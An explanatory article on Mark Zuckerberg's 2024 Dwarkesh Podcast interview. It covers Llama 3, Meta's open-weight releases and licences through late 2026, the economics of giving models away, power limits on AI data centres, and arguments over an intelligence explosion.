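# Mark Zuckerberg on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2024): Llama 3 and releasing the weights of frontier models

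## The interview, Llama 3 and what Meta released afterwards

On 18 April 2024 Dwarkesh Patel published *Mark Zuckerberg*, a 78-minute episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, his series of long interviews. Zuckerberg co-founded Facebook as a student and is chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta launched Llama 3, a new generation of the language models behind its AI assistant, on the same day and let the public download two of the models. The interview was part of that launch. Meta had given Patel material about the models beforehand, and his first question was about the new releases.

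Meta released the weights of its models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept those of their best models private. Patel spent a good part of the conversation asking whether Meta would continue to do this as its models became more expensive and perhaps more dangerous.

The interview begins with Llama 3 and the chips Meta bought, and after about eight minutes turns to why Meta wants general intelligence. At 25 minutes, Patel and Zuckerberg discuss energy as a limit on AI. From the 37th minute, Patel presses Zuckerberg for about 15 minutes on the dangers of releasing models. They then talk about the metaverse (Meta's virtual-reality project) and the emperor Augustus, whose example Zuckerberg uses to explain why investors cannot see the sense in giving a model away. They discuss the business case for doing so after the first hour. The last minutes cover Meta's own chip designs and a joke question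 about Google+, Google's failed social network.

### Weights, training and the quarrel over "open source"

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The numbers in that calculation are called weights, or parameters. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it, compares each prediction with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. The result is a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, and one with 405 billion takes up about 810 gigabytes.

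Inference means running the finished model to produce answers. A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time somebody asks it something, and Zuckerberg thought Meta's ratio of inference to training was probably much higher than most other companies' because so many people use its apps. That makes small models attractive because they are much cheaper to run, although a larger model can reach the same quality with less training, as Meta (2024) explained in its launch post.

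After the first round of training, a model can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning, a further round on a smaller set of data, changes how it behaves. For Llama 3, Meta used example prompts with good answers, together with rankings of better and worse ones. The rankings improved the model's reasoning as well as its tone. On hard reasoning questions, the model would sometimes write out the right chain of steps but fail to select it, and training on rankings taught it which chain to pick. Meta released two versions of each Llama 3 model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after, so developers could start from either.

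An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file containing its weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it for purposes the developer never thought of. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, and outsiders use the model through the developer's products or through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer can alter a closed model, turn a customer away or switch the model off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

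Zuckerberg calls Llama "open source" throughout the interview. Many software developers object, because for them the term has a fixed meaning, maintained by the non-profit Open Source Initiative. The Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* pointed out that a licence is open source only if it does not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and said Llama 2 was available "to some users under some conditions". Llama 3's licence had similar restrictions. It bound users to an acceptable-use policy, forbade them to improve any other large language model with Llama's output, and required the largest companies to get a separate agreement. The Initiative repeated its complaint in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, adding that it did not need its newer definition for AI systems because the licence failed the older one for ordinary software. A commenter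 on the Initiative's forum later noted that the Llama 4 licence excluded Europeans from the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

In the interview, Zuckerberg described the licence as very permissive apart from the limit on the largest companies. That description was fair for most people who wanted to download Llama and build something with it. The complaint is about what they may lawfully do with the weights afterwards, and "open-weight" is the more exact term because it doesn't imply which uses are allowed.

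### What Meta launched in April 2024

Meta released two models that day, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A third, with 405 billion, was still in training, and Zuckerberg hoped to release it later in the year. Most people would use Llama 3 through Meta AI, the company's assistant, without knowing the model's name. Meta put the assistant into the search boxes of Facebook and Messenger and connected it to Google and Bing for current information.

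Zuckerberg gave scores on one test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), of around 82 for the 70-billion-parameter model and around 85 so far for the unfinished 405-billion-parameter model. MMLU has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Each question has four options and the score is the percentage of right answers, so blind guessing earns about 25. The test measures breadth of knowledge and some short problem-solving, but not whether a model can use tools or keep at a long task, which developers now compete on. The comparison table in Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) covers business workflows, coding in a terminal and the operation of desktop software, and has no row for MMLU. The scores from April 2024 are therefore little help in comparing Llama 3 with the models of late 2026.

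Zuckerberg's remark about size was probably more telling. He said that the smallest Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the biggest Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model released the year before. When Patel later repeated this as "better", Zuckerberg corrected him, saying, "No, no, it's nearly as good." That still meant a user could now get roughly the same quality from a model about a ninth of the size.

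Meta also had human judges rank answers to 1,800 prompts covering twelve kinds of use, including coding, summarising and asking for advice. It hid the prompts from its own modelling teams so that nobody could tune a model to them. The comparison included Claude Sonnet, Mistral Medium and GPT-3.5, but not OpenAI's stronger GPT-4. Zuckerberg claimed only that the two released models were "leading for their scale". Meta hoped to match the best models with the one that was still training.

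### How Meta came to have the chips

Companies train and run large models on GPUs, processors first designed for graphics. Meta ordered H100s, Nvidia's GPUs for AI, around 2022, when Meta's share price was falling and investors were complaining about its spending. Patel asked why Meta had ordered them and whether Zuckerberg had seen the AI boom coming.

By his own account, Zuckerberg bought the GPUs because of Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook. Meta had mostly ranked posts from people and pages a user already followed, choosing among something like thousands of candidates. To compete with TikTok, it began recommending videos from accounts users didn't follow, and the pool grew to hundreds of millions. This required different infrastructure, and Meta did not have enough GPUs to catch up as fast as Zuckerberg wanted. To avoid being in that position again, he ordered enough for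 Reels and the feeds, then doubled the order for whatever might come next. He expected that to involve training large models too, but probably for recommending content.

"It came from being behind," Zuckerberg told Patel, adding that most of his decisions that look good in hindsight began with a mistake he did not want to repeat. This is one executive's recollection two years later, though it does not flatter him. By his account, Meta's early supply of AI chips was partly luck.

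At the time of the interview, Meta was on track to have about 350,000 GPUs by the end of 2024. It used only part of this fleet to train Llama, and much of it to rank videos and posts or answer users' requests. Meta had also begun to design its own chips, which took over inference for recommendations and advertising and freed the expensive Nvidia GPUs for training. Zuckerberg hoped to train large models on Meta's own chips eventually, though not Llama 4.

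### Why Meta's products needed general intelligence

By the time of the interview, Meta had set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The company had run a research group, FAIR, for about ten years and used the group's discoveries in its products, but Zuckerberg had not thought of general intelligence as a product in itself. After ChatGPT and the first good image generators appeared, he set up a second group to build leading models and put them into Meta's apps.

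At first the group assumed it could aim lower. Meta's uses for AI were mostly social, such as helping people talk to creators (those who post for an audience) and helping businesses sell things and answer customers. Meta did not prioritize programming for Llama 2, since few people would ask an assistant in WhatsApp coding questions. Zuckerberg said that working on these products changed his mind, and he gave two reasons.

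Zuckerberg said that training models on a lot of code had made them more rigorous and better at reasoning about subjects unrelated to code. He cited no measurements for this, and Meta's own figures are slightly at odds with it. Llama 3's initial training used four times more code than Llama 2's, but the full training dataset was seven times larger, so code's share of it seems to have fallen.

The other was a closer look at the tasks themselves. Customers who write to a business often do not know exactly what to ask for. A useful assistant has to work out what they want and help them get it over several exchanges, which Zuckerberg saw as a reasoning problem. If a competitor solved reasoning while Meta had only a basic chatbot, he said, "then our product is lame compared to what other people are building." So Meta raised its investment. This argument is defensive and assumes only that users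 will notice the difference between a model that reasons well and one that does not. It does not depend on any particular forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Patel asked whether the version of Llama that could do all this could also replace a programmer at Meta. Zuckerberg rejected the idea of a single threshold and said he expected AI to surpass people at most skills eventually, one capability at a time. He preferred to talk about giving people tools. When Patel suggested that a programmer might become ten times more productive, Zuckerberg said he hoped for more. He listed memory, video and reading human emotion among the capabilities still missing, and thought few others in the industry were working on the last of these. He also doubted that people would end up using one all-purpose AI. He argued that businesses would want their own AIs because they would not want to reach customers through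 one that also sold their competitors' products.

### Meta's releases since the interview

These are reasons to build a strong model, but Meta could have built one without releasing it. Zuckerberg told Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and Meta's record on releases since then is mixed.

- 23 July 2024: Meta released the weights of the 405-billion model, as Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports quality comparable to GPT-4's on many tasks. Meta held back versions for images, video and speech, which were still in development.
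- April 2025: Meta released the weights of Llama 4. Critics accused the company of having trained on test questions, which would inflate its scores. A Meta AI executive called this "simply not true", as Fortune (2026) recalled.
- 8 April 2026: Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presented the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the group at the centre of Zuckerberg's overhaul of the company's AI work. The public could use it in Meta's app and on its website, and selected customers through an API. It was a closed model and a turn away from the earlier strategy, as Bloomberg reported in *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). An upgrade, Muse Spark 1.1, followed on 9 July.
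- 10 August 2026: Meta went back to releasing weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion model small enough for personal computers. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), it carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard one that the Open Source Initiative accepts. Meta also promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios reported in *Zuckerberg*.
- 12 October 2026: Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. Both are closed.
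- 15 October 2026: Meta kept the August promise with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and comes under a licence of Meta's own.
- 9 November 2026: Meta launched Muse Ember, its smallest and cheapest Muse model and its most recent release as of early December, and sells access to it through its API.

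Muse Spark Open is some way behind the models Meta keeps for itself. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged it most likely to be Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, and by October Meta had released version 1.3 and Muse Wonder. He also placed it behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models from the summer. There was no such gap in April 2024, because the Llama 3 that developers could download was also the model behind Meta's own assistant.

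## Why Meta would give away a model that cost $10 billion

After the first hour, Patel asked Zuckerberg to suppose that Meta had spent $10 billion on a model, and that evaluators who could fine-tune it as well as question it had found it totally safe. Would he still release the weights? "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. When Patel asked whether it would help, Zuckerberg replied that Meta would have to evaluate that as time went on.

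Zuckerberg's reasoning started from a distinction between products and infrastructure. Meta does not publish Instagram's code, but it does publish much of the low-level technology its products run on, which other companies can use without taking Instagram's users. In 2024 he thought of Llama as infrastructure, similar to Meta's databases. If outsiders improved it, Meta's apps would improve too, and they would still be different enough from other companies' apps to keep their users.

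### Working the sum

Meta will have already spent the $10 billion when it decides whether to release the model, so that cost is the same either way. If Meta keeps the weights to itself, it earns some extra revenue, R, because nobody else can offer the same model. If it releases them, it gives up R but gains savings on its own computing, S, and other benefits, O, such as better products or fees from cloud companies. Releasing the weights is therefore worth more to Meta when S + O is greater than R.

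Zuckerberg gave a rough figure only for S. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, perhaps $100 billion or more. If outsiders found ways to make this work 10% more efficient, Meta would save $10 billion on $100 billion of spending. (This matches the cost of the model only by coincidence.) Ignoring O, Meta should then release the model if exclusivity is worth less than $10 billion. Zuckerberg thought exclusivity was worth fairly little as long as competitors had similar models, because Meta would not be giving away "some kind of crazy advantage".

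The training cost does matter when Meta decides whether to build the next model. A company that intends to release every model has to justify each $10 billion in advance, counting only the gains it would keep after the release. Zuckerberg's answer was that Meta builds the models its own apps need and then lets other people use them too. He explained this more clearly in his second interview with Patel, in April 2025.

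The 10% was hypothetical, and Zuckerberg applied it to the whole budget, but cheaper inference saves money only on inference. If, say, $40 billion of the $100 billion went on running models like the released one, a 10% improvement would save $4 billion.

The improvements also have to work on Meta's own systems. One way to run a model more cheaply is to store each weight in fewer bits. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion weights take up about 1,630 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and about 410 at four bits, so a company needs far fewer chips to hold them. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists two hosting companies that were serving the model in a four-bit format the day after its release. If an outsider finds a way to do this with less damage to the answers, Meta can use the method on its own copy. The method may help less with a closed model that has a different design,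 or on Meta's own chips.

Improving one part of a system also tends to improve the whole system by less. For Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote faster versions of some of the small programs that carry out the model's calculations on a GPU. Some ran up to 3.95 times as fast, but on one AMD chip the whole system became only 3% faster.

A further assumption is that outsiders would not have made the improvements without Meta's release. That was fairly plausible in April 2024, when Llama had few strong open-weight rivals. Now engineers can develop better methods on other companies' open-weight models, and Meta can adopt many of those methods without releasing anything. Competition lowers S, and it also lowers R, since customers will pay little for exclusive access to a model when they can download one nearly as good. Whether release still pays depends on which falls faster.

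### Server designs and language models

Zuckerberg's main evidence that giving technology away can pay was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published designs for its servers, network switches and data centres. He said the industry standardised on those designs and suppliers organised production around them, which raised volumes, lowered prices for everyone and saved Meta billions of dollars. He did not say how Meta calculated that figure.

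Open Compute worked because a factory that makes more of one server can usually make each one more cheaply. Model weights already cost almost nothing to copy, and having more people run Llama on their own machines does not reduce Meta's electricity bill. The nearest equivalent is the work that hardware and software companies put into making a popular model run well. Muse Spark Open, for example, has optimisations for AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia chips. If chipmakers tune their products to Meta's designs, Meta has more suppliers to choose from and may pay less, though this benefit is much less direct than buying cheaper servers. Releasing a model also carries a risk that sharing server designs did not, because a company can use Meta's model to build a rival assistant but would need more than Meta's servers to compete with Instagram.

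Hardware standards also last longer than model standards. A supplier with a production line for one server design has good reason to keep making it, but a developer can change models quickly. In April 2025, when Zuckerberg was arguing that the industry should build on American models, Patel said that software written around a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could easily switch to Llama 4. He added that Meta itself had changed the architecture between Llama 3 and Llama 4.

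Zuckerberg replied that models carry values. French users had told Meta that an early Llama sounded like an American who had learned French. He also worried that a model with ties to a foreign government might write code with weaknesses that government's intelligence agencies could exploit. These are reasons to care whose model people use, but they do not answer Patel's point that people who start with Llama can easily leave.

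### Avoiding another Apple and Google

Zuckerberg's other argument came from Meta's experience with phones. Apple and Google control what developers can offer on their mobile platforms and take a cut of the revenue. The fees bothered him less than Apple's refusal to let Meta launch some features. He feared that a handful of companies with closed models would gain the same power over AI and use their APIs to control what Meta could build.

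This explains why Meta trains its own models much better than why it releases them, because a closed Llama would have made Meta just as independent of OpenAI and Google. Releasing the weights gives other developers that independence, and Meta benefits only indirectly, if they build on Llama instead of a rival's API and Meta can use some of their work.

In April 2025, with several good open-weight models available, Patel asked why Meta didn't just use somebody else's. Zuckerberg said that a model's design fixes its size, which affects how much each answer costs and how long it takes. Meta had chosen the sizes of the first two Llama 4 models so that each would fit on a single server and respond quickly enough for voice. Fine-tuning another company's model would not change its size, cost or speed.

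He also doubted that the others would keep releasing weights if Meta stopped. Android, Google's phone operating system, had started out open and become more closed over time, and he thought some AI developers might be releasing models only because they had to compete with Meta. Meta's turn to closed models in April 2026 partly tested this. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 still came out that July, so Chinese developers evidently had other reasons to release weights, although a few months is a short trial.

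### When the model becomes the product

Zuckerberg acknowledged that release might not pay if the model turned out to be "more of the product itself". The calculation would then be trickier, he said, because Meta would be commoditising itself. In the sum, R would grow. People use Instagram for the posts and videos, which a competitor can't get from Llama's weights. But if Meta charged for each answer, customers would be paying mostly for the model, and any company with the weights could sell them the same answers.

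In 2024 Zuckerberg did not think Meta was in that position. A year later he expected part of the business to move towards it. Meta would offer a free assistant, probably funded by advertising, and a premium service for people who wanted more computing power than the free one could supply. He said that not everyone would want a thousand software-engineering agents, but those who did might pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for them.

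Meta first charged developers for a model, Muse Spark 1.1, in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Says Its First Pay-to-Use AI Model Outperforms Google* (2026). Fortune reported that Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" against OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put the rivals' prices at $25 to $50 per million output tokens (the fragments of words that companies count to measure use) and Meta's at a fraction of that. In October, Meta began selling Muse Wonder through its API and its programming tool, Muse Code, and said that subscribers to its Muse app would get the model before other users.

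Muse Wonder looks a lot like Zuckerberg's exception, but Meta has given other reasons for keeping it closed. On launch day, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, later said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to Bloomberg reporting in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). The commercial motive is a reasonable inference from how Meta sells the model, and Wang's reasons could also be true.

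Muse Spark 1.2 fits the exception less well. Meta launched it as a closed, paid model and promised to release its weights five days later, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Within a day of the open version's arrival in October, five outside companies were selling access to it, all at $4.25 per million output tokens. So Meta will release a model it also sells, even though customers can then buy something very similar elsewhere. One explanation is that R falls as a model ages, so exclusive control of the older model was worth less once Meta had Muse Wonder to sell.

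Meta's paid service also gives it customer data to train on, which it doesn't get when developers run released weights privately. Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to AI models, offers a version of Muse Spark 1.2 called Contributor. It is the same model at a substantially lower price, and in return Meta may train on customers' inputs and the model's outputs. In 2024 Zuckerberg presented contributions from outsiders as a reason for openness, but Meta can now get some of them by discounting a closed service.

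### What the licences ask in return

A company that releases a model can still earn some revenue from it through the licence. Llama's licence set a limit of 700 million users, aimed at the largest companies. Zuckerberg said he did not want to stop Microsoft or Amazon from using Llama, but that Meta should get a share of the revenue if they resold it. Nearly all the major cloud companies already had deals with Meta to offer Llama 2. He did not know how significant this income would become, and said it was "not the main thing that we're doing".

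Patel returned to the licence in April 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just promised an open-weight model and mocked Meta's user limit. DeepSeek's licence was far more permissive than Llama's, which required developers to display "Built with Llama" and to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they trained with it. Zuckerberg did not find this onerous. He said the complaints came from "open-source purists" and that companies were not telling Meta that the limit put them off. Meta would have to reconsider, he said, if good alternatives appeared and the licence began to drive people away.

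By October 2026 the alternatives had appeared, and Meta's new licence for Muse Spark Open restricts many more companies than the old one did. A company needs a separate licence from Meta to deploy the model in its products if its total revenue exceeds a threshold, which Lambert gives as $20 million a month. Plenty of mid-sized companies earn that much, or $240 million a year, whereas only a few giants have the 700 million users that the old licence set as its threshold. Because the new test counts all of a company's revenue, a retail chain could apparently need Meta's permission for a small shopping assistant that earns nothing.

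The licence also calls for a "Built with Muse" label, imposes an acceptable-use policy and extends its terms to the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may use those outputs as synthetic training data. It allows internal research and applications. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations, but he considers such a licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back. The smaller Muse Glimmer has a standard Apache licence with no revenue threshold.

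### Whether Llama became the standard

Developers had to settle on Llama for it to do for Meta what Open Compute had done. In April 2025 Zuckerberg said that Llama had been the only really innovative open-weight model a year earlier and that there were now a lot of good ones. He was pleased about this, and thought open-weight models were on track to become the most used that year. Patel pointed out that Llama 4 Maverick, one of the two models Meta had just released, was 35th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Zuckerberg said that Meta could easily have tuned a version to come near the top, and that he cared more about what people valued in Meta's own assistant. The assistant had almost a billion monthly users, but they had found it in WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, so the figure is weak evidence of how many developers had chosen Llama.

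By October 2026 Chinese developers were well ahead in open-weight models. Leaving out two American models released that month, Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese models that were better than the best Western one. He estimated that the two releases had cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half, leaving the American ones "behind but relevant".

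That measures capability, and adoption does not follow it exactly. Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first, so Muse Spark Open may have more users than its rank suggests. But the industry is far from building to one company's design, since developers can now choose among dozens of models and replace one with another.

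### Augustus and the charge of self-interest

Zuckerberg told Patel that many investors assumed openness was a temporary phase before Meta made its models proprietary. He compared this to Rome under Augustus, where, he said, people thought of peace as a short rest before their enemies attacked again. Augustus wanted to turn a militaristic economy into one in which everybody could gain, and hardly anyone at the time could imagine that.

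The comparison suggests how investors might overlook a good strategy, but it isn't evidence that this strategy is good. The investors have since proved partly right. Meta now keeps its best models closed, as they expected, but it still releases others.

Patience, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, sees the August 2026 releases as a way for Meta, which makes no phones or personal computers, to reach people with a free model that runs on other companies' machines. He also notes that the release came with a 14-page letter from Zuckerberg that included requests to policymakers in Washington. Kitson points to another possible benefit in Europe, where the AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risks.

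Zuckerberg could fairly reply that he never claimed to be doing charity. He told Patel that releasing models would be good for developers "and also good for us", and said Meta would release the $10 billion model on the condition that doing so helped the company. A selfish motive also doesn't make a release less useful to others. Zuckerberg's own example was Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, which worked on the transistor to improve long-distance calling, though it turned out to matter far more in other fields. The charge of self-interest has more force as a warning to anyone planning to rely on Meta. Developers who have downloaded Muse Spark Open can keep their copies, but Meta has given them no reason to expect the next model if it decides that releasing it wouldn't help the company.

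## Why Zuckerberg expected energy to limit AI and doubted an intelligence explosion

The $10 billion model in Patel's question would also need a great deal of electricity, and Zuckerberg expected AI companies to run short of that before they ran short of money. For several years even rich companies could not buy as many GPUs as they wanted. By April 2024 that shortage was easing, and companies were planning to spend heavily on data centres. He thought they would reach the limits of the power supply before extra spending stopped paying off. A new power plant, or a transmission line across other people's land, needs government permits and takes years to build. Patel asked whether the underlying shortage was still one of money, and imagined a budget of $1 trillion. Zuckerberg replied that he thought the constraint was time.

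He said that many data centres ran on 50 or 100 megawatts and a big one on perhaps 150. Nobody had yet built a 1-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre, which he compared to using the entire output of a sizeable nuclear plant to train a model. He was confident that somebody would build one, "but it's not going to be next year."

Physical constraints were Zuckerberg's main reason for doubting an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in capability driven by AI that improves AI. He thought they made it unlikely that AI would go from somewhat intelligent to extremely intelligent overnight, as some people feared, and would give people time to adjust. He did not expect progress to stop, though he said nobody in the industry could be sure it would continue at the same rate.

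Patel suggested that a company could get around the problem by spreading a training run over several sites. Zuckerberg called that a big question. He added that training might come to consist largely of using models to generate synthetic training data, which is closer to inference. That work is easier to spread out because each copy of a model can generate data independently.

### Converting chips into megawatts

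Meta trained its largest models on two clusters, each with up to about 24,000 GPUs wired together to work on one job. Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, gives a good idea of how much power they needed. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI switched it on in September 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, estimates that Colossus 1's computing hardware needed 139 megawatts at that point, or about 1.39 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the servers and network around it.

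At that rate, 24,000 chips need about 33 megawatts. A data centre also uses power for cooling, so Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* multiplies the hardware's power by about 1.2 for big operators such as Amazon. This brings one Meta cluster to about 40 megawatts, well within the capacity of the data centres Zuckerberg described.

A 1-gigawatt site would have about 833 megawatts left for hardware, enough for 600,000 H100s, or 25 of Meta's clusters. Even the 350,000 GPUs the company expected to own by the end of 2024 would have used less than 600 megawatts if Meta had put them all in one place.

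### The first gigawatt data centre

Zuckerberg was right about the following year. At the end of 2025 the largest site had about 626 megawatts of computing hardware, or some 750 with cooling. The first to pass 1 gigawatt was the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates this to March 2026. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives 910 megawatts of hardware for that month, or about 1.1 gigawatts in total. The hardware alone passed 1 gigawatt around October.

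The month is uncertain, because Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be off by a factor of more than 1.4. Musk had announced a gigawatt for Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, in January 2026, but 3DTested reported that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's computing hardware at 239 megawatts that month and 946 megawatts by mid-June.

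Land clearing at New Carlisle began in February 2024, so the first gigawatt site was already under construction when Zuckerberg spoke to Patel. The site took about 25 months from the start of clearing, not counting earlier planning and permits. Its power came from the grid, and the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power, expects new data centres to use twice as much electricity by 2030 as all its current customers combined, according to Government Technology.

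Other developers ran into the delays Zuckerberg had predicted. Cleanview found that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia had grown from two years to as much as seven, and manufacturers quoted up to seven years for the most efficient gas turbines. OpenAI's partner Crusoe tried to avoid the wait in Abilene, Texas, by building its own power plant with turbines derived from jet engines. It finished the first two buildings in a year, but power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter, and the next two buildings were not finished by March 2026 as planned.

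Zuckerberg correctly predicted that a shortage of power would cause problems. His forecast was fairly safe, though, because he named no date beyond "not next year" and a site of that size would have taken more than a year to build even with plenty of power. The shortage has delayed individual projects but has not stopped overall growth. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

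### Meta's sites in Ohio and Louisiana

Meta has had more trouble than Amazon. Its Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, had about 471 megawatts of computing hardware running at the end of August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Meta put some of the chips in weatherproof tents and relies partly on gas turbines at the site. In August, a dozen more tents looked finished but were not yet connected to their power plants. Epoch AI had expected Prometheus to pass 1 gigawatt in May 2026 but now projects that it will do so in the middle of 2027.

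The Hyperion site in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is larger and further behind. Contractors began clearing the land in December 2024, and by September 2026 they had completed three of the buildings. As of late November, none of its computing hardware was running. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects the first 1,117 megawatts at the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to have two gas plants ready beside the campus, and 2,064 megawatts a year later.

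Meta has meanwhile ordered 10 gas-fired power plants for Hyperion, more than triple the number in the initial plan (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). In July it raised its planned investment from $10 billion to $50 billion for a 5-gigawatt site, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026). If Epoch AI's dates hold, Meta will run the first chips four years after clearing the ground. Hyperion supports Zuckerberg's point about lead times better than New Carlisle does.

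### A model that trains its successor

Later, Patel raised the possibility of a slower intelligence explosion. Meta had trained Llama 3 to pick out its best chains of reasoning, and he asked why this would not become a loop in which each model writes better training data, making the next model smarter. He was thinking of many months or years, so Zuckerberg's point that nothing would happen overnight did not answer him.

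Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to each of 1,000 hard mathematics problems and a program checks the answers. The developer discards the wrong solutions and trains the next model on the rest. If that model solves more of the problems, it can try harder ones and produce training data for another round. This loop needs a reliable way to tell good output from bad. A program can check a sum or run code, but it can't easily judge whether business advice is good or a research idea is worth pursuing. Without such a check, the next model may learn the previous model's mistakes.

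Zuckerberg agreed that the loop could work, but only within the limits of a model's architecture, the way its calculations are structured. He did not think a model with 8 billion parameters could catch up with the best models, which had hundreds of billions and incorporated newer research into their design. When Patel pointed out that Meta hoped to release those too, Zuckerberg replied that chips limit what software can do, and that the energy available for inference limits how big a model anyone can run. He did not think "the runaway case" was particularly likely.

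The architecture part of this reply is weak because a successor does not have to share its predecessor's design, and AI could help researchers find a better one. Meta was also unsure of the limits of its own design. It had expected the 70-billion-parameter model to level off during training, but the model was still learning after about 15 trillion tokens. Meta stopped because it wanted the GPUs to test ideas for Llama 4. This better supports Zuckerberg's point about hardware, since Meta ran short of computing time before it reached the limit of the architecture.

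### More from each megawatt

Even so, a limit on power is not a limit on capability. Roughly speaking, what a company gets from a data centre depends on three quantities multiplied together:

useful work = power × calculations per unit of energy × useful work per calculation

The need to get permits and build power plants slows growth in the power supply. Better chips increase the amount of computation each unit of energy provides, and better software and training methods increase the capability gained from that computation.

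Chips have already improved a lot. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing grows about 3.3 times in a year and power 2.3 times, so computing per megawatt rises by about 40%. Colossus 1 needed 1.39 kilowatts for each H100. Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will do the work of 5.24 million H100s with 2,064 megawatts, or about 0.39 kilowatts each. But companies still have to design, manufacture and install new chips, so these gains take time too.

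Software can change faster. The smallest Llama 3 model was nearly as good as a Llama 2 model about nine times its size, and it needed roughly a ninth of the computation for each answer. But nearly all of the gain was in running the model. The computation for training grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, and Llama 3 had seven times as much data, so training the smaller model still took about four-fifths as much computation as training the larger one.

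### How Zuckerberg's view changed

In April 2025 Patel again put the case for an intelligence explosion to Zuckerberg, in a stronger form. He said many AI developers believed that once they had automated software engineering and AI research, they could run millions of copies of an AI researcher and repeat the progress from Llama 1 to Llama 4 in weeks or months. Zuckerberg found this "pretty compelling". He said Meta was building coding and AI research agents specifically to advance Llama, and guessed that AI would write most of the code for that work within 12 to 18 months.

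He still disagreed that the takeoff would be fast. Nvidia needed time to get each new generation of systems working reliably, and companies had to build the data centers, connect the chips and find the power. He also thought people and AI assistants would have to learn from each other over time, since a new assistant can't remember a conversation from two years ago.

His best example was a Meta team that had tried to automate experiments on ad ranking, using the company's record of past tests to suggest new ones. The team already had more good ideas than it could test. It was short of both computing power and users to test on, because each experiment needed hundreds of thousands or millions of users to give a statistically reliable result. An AI would therefore help only if its ideas were better than the human ones already chosen for testing.

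This argument is stronger than the one about power plants because it also applies to more efficient training methods, which take chips to test. The shortage of users matters less, since researchers can test many improvements to a language model without showing them to the public.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company had seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement slow but undeniable and said superintelligence was "now in sight".

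Zuckerberg went much further in his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, writing that a system working on its own efficiency could theoretically get "100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". If the record for power keeps doubling every ten months, a hundredfold increase in power would take about five and a half years, while a hundredfold gain in efficiency would need no new power plants.

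He also saw that a self-improving system running on a small part of the world's computing power might end up with more effective computing power than everyone else combined. If it became 100 times as efficient and nobody else made the same gain, 1% of the world's total would be enough. One company could then get far ahead of all the others, which would undermine his argument that AI is safer when many people have comparable systems.

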